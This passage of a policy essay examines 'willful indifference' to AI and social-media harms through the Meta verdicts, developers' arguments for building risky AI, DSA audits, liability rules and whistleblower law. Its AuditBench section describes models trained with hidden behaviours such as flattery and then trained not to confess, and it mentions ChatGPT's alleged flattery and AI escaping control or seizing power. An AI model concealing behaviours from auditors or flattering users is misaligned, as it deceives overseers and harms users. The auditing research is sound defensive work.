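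In a second *Verdict Form* from the trial, the jury found by clear and convincing evidence that Meta had acted with malice, oppression or fraud. In California, malice includes despicable conduct with a "willful and conscious disregard of the rights or safety of others", which is close to willful indifference. But malice also includes intending to injure someone, and fraud is different from both. The form doesn't show which of these the jurors found. Two of the twelve dissented on liability, and Meta appealed in July, according to the Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026).

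In New Mexico the jury did consider willfulness. MLex, a legal news service, reported that the jury found 37,500 violations on each of two counts and imposed the maximum of $5,000 for each violation. But these counts concerned trade practices, and a company can willfully mislead its customers without expecting every harm that follows. The judge later ruled on the harm itself. According to ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay $567M by New Mexico court* (2026), he found that Meta had intentionally used features such as endless scrolling to keep people on its platforms longer, and that these features contributed to depression, self-harm and eating disorders among young people. As he described it, Meta intended to hold users' attention, and the illness was a side effect. *Meta ordered to pay $567 million in New Mexico* (Hay, Knauth and Novak Jones, 2026) reported that he compared the effects to factory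 pollution that spreads beyond the factory. Meta said it would appeal.

The settlement with the states did not establish what Meta knew. Ortutay gives Meta's 2025 revenue as $201 billion, so $17 billion is about one month's revenue. Still, Meta agreed to pay roughly seven years after its researchers made the slide about body image, whereas DuPont paid almost nothing for more than twenty years. When it announced the deal, Meta (2026) called on TikTok and YouTube to adopt the same measures, since teenagers move between dozens of apps. A company has good reason to want this if it would lose users by fixing its product alone.

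Scientists still disagree about whether social media causes mental illness in teenagers. Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski, in *The Association between Adolescent Well-Being and Digital Technology Use* (2019), found that differences in technology use accounted for at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being in large surveys. Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin, in *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022), compared American colleges that got Facebook at different times and found that students' mental health got worse when it arrived. But those students were older than the teenagers on Instagram, and Facebook was a much simpler product in the mid-2000s. Even if the average effect is small, a minority could be severely harmed. The Los Angeles jury didn't have to settle any of this, because it only had to decide whether the companies' negligence was a "substantial factor" in one person's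 problems.

This dispute affects whether there is a societal-scale harm to classify, but not what Meta expected. If Instagram turned out to be harmless on the whole, a company that had believed otherwise and carried on would have avoided societal-scale harm only by luck.

Commentators often compare these cases to tobacco, whose manufacturers spent decades denying dangers that their own scientists had recognised. They also cite the Ford Pinto, but Gary Schwartz's *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991) shows that a Ford memo central to the popular account is misread. In that account, the memo calculated that paying for burn deaths would cost Ford less than spending $11 per car on a safer fuel tank. Ford had prepared the memo to argue against a proposed regulation, and it covered all American cars and light trucks. It was about fuel leaks when vehicles roll over, while the Pinto was notorious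 for catching fire when hit from behind. The memo took its value of $200,000 per life from the regulator and didn't estimate what Ford would pay in lawsuits. There was other evidence against Ford, including crash tests that had revealed the tank's weakness and cheap improvements that the company had passed up.

### Developers who expect a catastrophe

Some AI developers have disclosed the risks they foresee without a leak. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all signed the 2023 statement on extinction, and their companies have continued to build more powerful systems. In 2025 Amodei put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%. Under a literal reading of TASRA's decision tree, such a catastrophe would be Type 4, willful indifference.

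Anthropic defends its work by arguing that powerful AI is probably coming whatever it does, so it is better to have safety-minded companies at the frontier than to leave the field to less careful ones. On this view, what matters is how much a company changes the risk. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20% if Anthropic abstains and 18% if it takes part. Taking part is then safer, even though the company is knowingly helping to build something with an 18% chance of disaster. Classification under the taxonomy depends on the 18% risk and does not account for the two-point reduction. DuPont could not defend itself this way, because no other company would have put PFOA in West Virginia's water if it had not.

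Nobody can observe either number. A new competitor may make the others hurry, so the true figure without Anthropic might have been 15%. Every developer can also make the same argument. Several companies may each believe they are more careful than all their rivals, but at most one can be right. People worried about AI have twice added a leading competitor to the race. OpenAI began as a non-profit concerned with safety, and Anthropic's founders left it to start a company they hoped would be safer.

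The argument supports building powerful AI, which a company interested only in money would do anyway. That doesn't make the argument false, but it does mean we can learn little about a developer's motives from its decision to build. We can learn more from what the company gives up when safety and profit conflict.

On 30 November 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that smaller-scale research would continue. Anthropic accepted at least some inconvenience, unlike X-corp in the paper's story, which never found a convenient time to change its strategy.

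In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave a median estimate that Anthropic's six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by two to three days. Critics can take this as a sign that the sacrifice was mostly symbolic, while Anthropic can cite it in support of its original argument, because if six weeks of restraint by a leading developer postpones those capabilities so little, abstaining altogether might not postpone them much either. The estimate covers only timing, though, and not whatever Anthropic manages to do for security and alignment in those six weeks, which was its stated reason for the delay.

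## What outside pressure could change

Critch and Russell conclude from the X-corp story that inventing safer methods isn't enough, because a profitable company can decline to use them. They want those methods to become worldwide industry standards that nobody can ignore, backed by professional codes, regulators, political pressure and law. Companies with many users would keep records of how their products affect those users' well-being. Outsiders would examine the companies continually, as they now examine makers of food and drugs. The AI systems would have to be understandable enough for staff to explain them to an auditor.

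X-corp's users are in much the same position as people whose food contains lead. A single meal has no effect they could notice, but years of such meals can damage their mental health, so governments test food instead of waiting for complaints.

In the incentive formula, a standard that binds every company mainly lowers *C*, the profit lost by fixing the product. For X-corp, it cuts that loss from $350 million to $50 million, because the rival has to make the fix too. A voluntary standard may not reduce the loss as much, because the rival could drop out.

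The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, suggests that AI companies do back out of safety pledges. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if they neared a danger threshold, and some now made a pause depend on what competitors did. Published safety frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

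The institute campaigns on AI risk, and this affects its choice of indicators. One is whether a company endorsed a 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organised. The panel also included Stuart Russell, who co-wrote TASRA, and David Krueger, who co-wrote ARCHES. The grades are therefore best read as the opinion of worried experts, though anyone can check whether a company has changed its published pledges. None of the 37 indicators covers whether a company keeps the accounts of users' well-being that Critch and Russell proposed.

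### Audits

An audit can raise *p*, the chance that someone holds the company to account. An audit with an independent 15% chance of catching the harm would raise X-corp's *p* from 10% to 23.5%, enough to make it fix the product, so even a fairly poor audit can work if a penalty follows. X-corp's own audit may have lowered *p*, because people took its inconclusive result for a clean one and had less reason to keep looking.

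Some companies audit their own AI systems. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues, most of them at Google, set out a procedure for this in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020). Before launch, an internal team defines what the product is for and whom it might hurt, maps who built which part, collects the design documents, tests the system for failures, weighs the risks, and writes a plan to deal with them. Such a team can see training data and early designs that outsiders rarely get, but it reports to the managers whose decisions it questions. The audit's main use against willful indifference may be the written record it leaves for a court or a journalist to find.

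The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to undergo outside audits.

- Article 34 requires a yearly assessment of the serious risks that a service creates, including risks from its algorithms to minors, public health and users' well-being.
- Article 35 requires the company to reduce those risks.
- Article 37 makes it pay for a yearly independent audit. The auditor's fee can't depend on the result, and a company that rejects the auditor's recommendations must explain why.
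- Article 40 lets regulators demand an explanation of how the algorithms work and how the company tests them, and gives approved researchers access to data.

If the DSA covered X-corp's product, the company would be required to explain its testing to a European regulator. The DSA probably would not cover a private office messaging app, and these articles apply to a chatbot only if it counts as a platform or a search engine.

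The first DSA audits shared some weaknesses with X-corp's audits. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compared the 2024 reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. The auditors, from the accounting firms EY and KPMG, used methods suited to financial controls, such as reading documents, interviewing managers and checking that a safeguard existed on the day they looked. A/B tests and retraining keep changing a recommender system, so auditors can learn little about the next month from a check on one day. When checking compliance with the ban on targeting adverts at minors, Meta's auditors accepted the ages users had given.

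TikTok got a worse audit result because its auditors admitted that they couldn't get enough evidence about every change to its recommender system. YouTube passed based on a claim of "reasonable accuracy" with no supporting figures. Inconclusive evidence counted against TikTok, as it did not for X-corp, but this pattern rewards auditors for leaving out what they couldn't check. The companies also choose and pay their auditors. Solarova and colleagues read only the public versions of the reports and looked at three narrow rules, so auditors may have examined the yearly risk assessments more closely.

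Regulators have since challenged those assessments directly. In May 2026 the EU fined the online marketplace Temu €200 million, The Brussels Times' *EU hits Temu with largest-ever fine under Digital Services Act* reported. The fine was for failing to study a harm properly. According to the European Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026), Temu had described the risks of online shopping in general instead of examining its own service. Testers working for the Commission bought products on the site and found that a very high percentage of the chargers failed basic safety tests.

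In October the European Commission accepted a plan for Temu to study, among other things, whether its recommendations spread illegal goods, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026). But the €200m fine was well under 1% of the yearly revenue of Temu's parent company, and it is much easier to test whether a charger is unsafe than whether people's relationships have become worse.

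Cases about design are closer to X-corp's but less advanced. In February the Commission reached a preliminary finding that TikTok's endless scrolling can push people into "autopilot mode". *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported that TikTok called this "categorically false". A second preliminary finding followed on 6 November. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes "rabbit holes", in which someone who watches videos about sadness or body image gets more and more of them.

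The DSA's penalties could also give a company a reason to hide violations. The text adopted by the Council of the EU caps national fines at 6% of worldwide turnover for breaking the main duties, but at 1% for withholding information or refusing an inspection. Daily penalties make a long refusal expensive, but a company might still prefer the smaller fine.

### What auditors can learn from a model

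Critch and Russell argued in 2023 that auditing would need "alternatives or refinements to deep learning", the method of training large neural networks behind most current AI. They hoped for systems that perform about as well and that people can understand. No such alternative has replaced deep learning in the strongest models of 2026. Researchers have made more progress on refinements, especially tools for examining a network's internal activity.

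Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured in *AuditBench* how much such tools help an auditor. They trained 56 versions of an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or opposition to AI regulation, and then trained them not to confess. The auditor was an AI agent running on a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and it made 16 attempts on each version with each set of tools. In each attempt, it questioned the version and submitted ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the attempt succeeded if any guess was right.

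The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs using only ordinary chat. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without examining the target's internals. It used a second model to write many text fragments, which the target then continued outside the usual chat format. Interpretability tools did less well, and one that tried to steer the target towards honesty lowered success to 22.3%. Most of the best tool's gain came from targets that had learned their behaviour from documents about it. The gain largely disappeared for targets that had learned from example conversations and then had the tougher training against confessing.

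These figures could be too high or too low for a real audit. The agent was told there was a behaviour to find and had ten guesses, and the success rate doesn't measure how often it would flag a model that had no such behaviour. But a stronger model or a patient human might find more. For willful indifference, the most useful result may be that the agent reliably found flattery and emotional bonding through ordinary conversation. States suing OpenAI allege similar behaviour by ChatGPT, and an auditor can look for it without interpretability tools.

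### Finding harm without understanding the system

The auditors could have found out whether X-corp's product hurt people without knowing how it worked, although TASRA treats the opacity of the company's testing system as the main obstacle to the audit. Doctors used aspirin for decades before anyone knew its mechanism. The auditors could have given the feature to some randomly chosen users, withheld it from others and asked both groups how they were doing.

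Hunt Allcott and colleagues measured Facebook's effect on users' well-being from outside the company. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), they paid randomly chosen users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks and found that well-being rose by about 0.09 standard deviations, a small effect. An experiment needs about 1,900 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size. A company that runs A/B tests on millions of users could easily run one.

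X-corp would need to choose the groups carefully, because its users cause problems for each other. In the messaging example, the app makes everyone in an office worse off, and people without it suffer most. If X-corp gave the app to a random half of each office, it might find that users were happier than non-users and advertise the result. It would have to assign whole offices to each group instead. If offices have 50 people and 5% of the variation in well-being lies between offices, the experiment needs about 134 offices, or 6,700 people, in each group.

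Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues found a real case of this problem in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023). American students wanted an average of $59 to leave TikTok for four weeks while their peers stayed, but would have paid $28 to have everyone leave, including themselves.

The paper's premise is therefore too strong for X-corp, which lacked a measurement. Interpretability would still help afterwards, because a trial can show that a product does harm without showing which of its many settings causes it. Engineers who knew the cause could remove the harmful part and keep the rest, which lowers *C*. Interpretability matters more for catastrophic risks, because nobody can run a trial to see how often a model tries to seize power when it has a real chance.

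### Liability and the incentive not to know

Liability sets *F*, the penalty. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) stress in *Catastrophic Liability* that American courts judge negligence by reasonable practice, even where common practice is worse. In 1932 a court found a tugboat in breach of its duty for lacking a working radio, although most tugs lacked one, because a radio cost so little compared with the cargo. By the same reasoning, an AI company couldn't excuse its failure to run well-being studies by pointing out that its rivals don't run them either. Voluntary standards could gain legal force in this way. But negligence is hard for victims to prove, because the company holds most of the evidence about how much care it took.

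Under strict liability, victims do not have to prove that a company was careless, but they still have to show that its product caused the harm. Companies also pay for harms that nobody could have foreseen, which may discourage some useful products.

Punitive damages are added to compensation, usually for conduct that is deliberate or close to it. In principle, they can make up for a low chance of getting caught. A court could add $9 billion in punitive damages to $1 billion in compensation to make X-corp treat the whole harm as its own cost. The US Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few awards with more than a single-digit ratio of punitive damages to compensation would be constitutional, so nine to one is about the limit.

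However, penalizing a company for knowing about a harm also penalizes it for finding out. Suppose X-corp thinks there is an even chance that a new feature does $1 billion of harm. A cheap study would show whether it does, and removing the harm would cost $200 million. The table shows what X-corp expects to pay under different rules, assuming it cares only about money.

| Rule | Cost without a study | Cost with a study |
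|---|---|---|
| $1 billion whether or not it knew, 10% chance of paying | $50 million | $50 million; it continues |
| The same, 30% chance of paying | $150 million | $100 million; it fixes any harm |
| $1 billion, or $5 billion if it knew, 10% chance of paying | $50 million | $100 million; it fixes any harm |
| The same, plus a certain $60 million fine for not studying | $110 million | $100 million; it fixes any harm |

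In the third row, the extra penalty would make X-corp fix a harm that it knew about, so X-corp avoids knowing and saves $50 million. Strict liability doesn't give X-corp this reason to avoid knowing, and in the second row it makes the study worth paying for. Rules on negligence and willful blindness reduce the problem, because a court can hold a company responsible for what it should have known or took steps not to learn. But it is hard to prove that a company should have run a particular study. Meta's best-known slide about teenage girls came from asking them questions, and a competitor that hadn't asked would have had no such findings to leak.

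A duty to measure harm and disclose the results is the most direct response. The fine in the last row can be fairly small because a regulator can easily tell whether a company has submitted a study, whereas the harm may stay hidden for decades. The Temu case shows that the EU will enforce such a duty, but also that a company can meet it on paper with an assessment that contains nothing specific. Kierans and colleagues describe a worse example from Japan's nuclear industry before the Fukushima disaster of 2011, where formal compliance coexisted with "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge. A regulator could make such evasion harder by fixing the questions and methods in advance and having outsiders collect the data.

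Lawmakers have been cautious about AI liability, and the EU abandoned its proposed AI Liability Directive in early 2025. Kierans and colleagues suggest that capped liability, which American nuclear operators have had since 1957, could persuade AI companies to adopt strict safety standards voluntarily. A cap limits *F* but doesn't reduce the possible harm, so most of any reduction in harm would have to come from the standards.

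### Whistleblowers

Protecting employees who speak up about a harm raises *p*. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects some staff at companies that develop the most powerful AI models. It bars retaliation against them for reporting a catastrophic danger, or a breach of the Act, to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

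The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A "catastrophic" risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as an AI-assisted biological attack or a model escaping its developer's control. This would not help X-corp's employees, because their company makes millions of people slightly worse off rather than causing a single incident of this kind.

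California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report illegal conduct, and the EU's 2019 directive covers breaches of EU law, but X-corp may not have broken any law. Whistleblowers can also complain to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that a company misled its investors, as Frances Haugen did with Facebook. The agency can pay them 10% to 30% of the money it collects in large cases. Such a complaint works only if the company's public statements contradict what it knows, so it would fail against a company that says nothing about well-being. New duties to measure and disclose would therefore strengthen whistleblower protection too, because staff could safely report a company for staying silent.

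A company can also weaken a good policy in practice. The Future of Life Institute rated Meta's whistleblowing policy as reasonable, but found that Meta undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways.

### The case against heavier rules

Rules cost money, including for makers of products that never hurt anyone. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues, in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), estimated that the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, drove about a third of apps out of Google's app store and halved the rate at which new ones appeared. Similarly, Sam Peltzman found in 1973 that the number of new drugs fell by more than half after the United States began to require proof that they worked, though other researchers attributed part of the fall to other causes. Critch and Russell's proposal for well-being accounts would avoid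 some of this burden because a company could launch a product first and measure its effects afterwards, but that would not help against a catastrophe.

Large companies can afford compliance staff more easily than small ones, so rules may protect the firms they are meant to restrain. Garrett Johnson and colleagues found in *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023) that websites used 15% fewer outside technology suppliers just after the GDPR took effect, and that the supplier market became 17% more concentrated. The usual response is to exempt small companies, as the DSA does with its strictest duties. But the companion chatbot with twenty million users would escape those duties, even if all its users were European.

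Regulators may also come to serve the industry they oversee, which economists call regulatory capture. Critch and Russell raise this danger, citing the oil and tobacco industries, and think an AI industry could interfere with regulation much faster than those did. One defence is to avoid relying on a single agency, because a company would find it harder to win over a regulator, outside researchers with access to data, and every jury that might hear a case. It could still lobby lawmakers to weaken all three.

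Companies might also move to avoid regulation. Critch and Russell warn that local rules may only change where harmful algorithms operate. The DSA applies to services offered to people in the EU wherever the company is based, including Temu and TikTok, which have Chinese parent companies. To escape it, a company has to give up European customers or hold products back from them, as Meta did when it launched its social network Threads in the EU five months late in 2023. This kind of rule can protect Europeans from a product like X-corp's, but it does much less against a catastrophe that starts in a country without such rules and then spreads. Those risks would require worldwide standards, as Critch and Russell propose.
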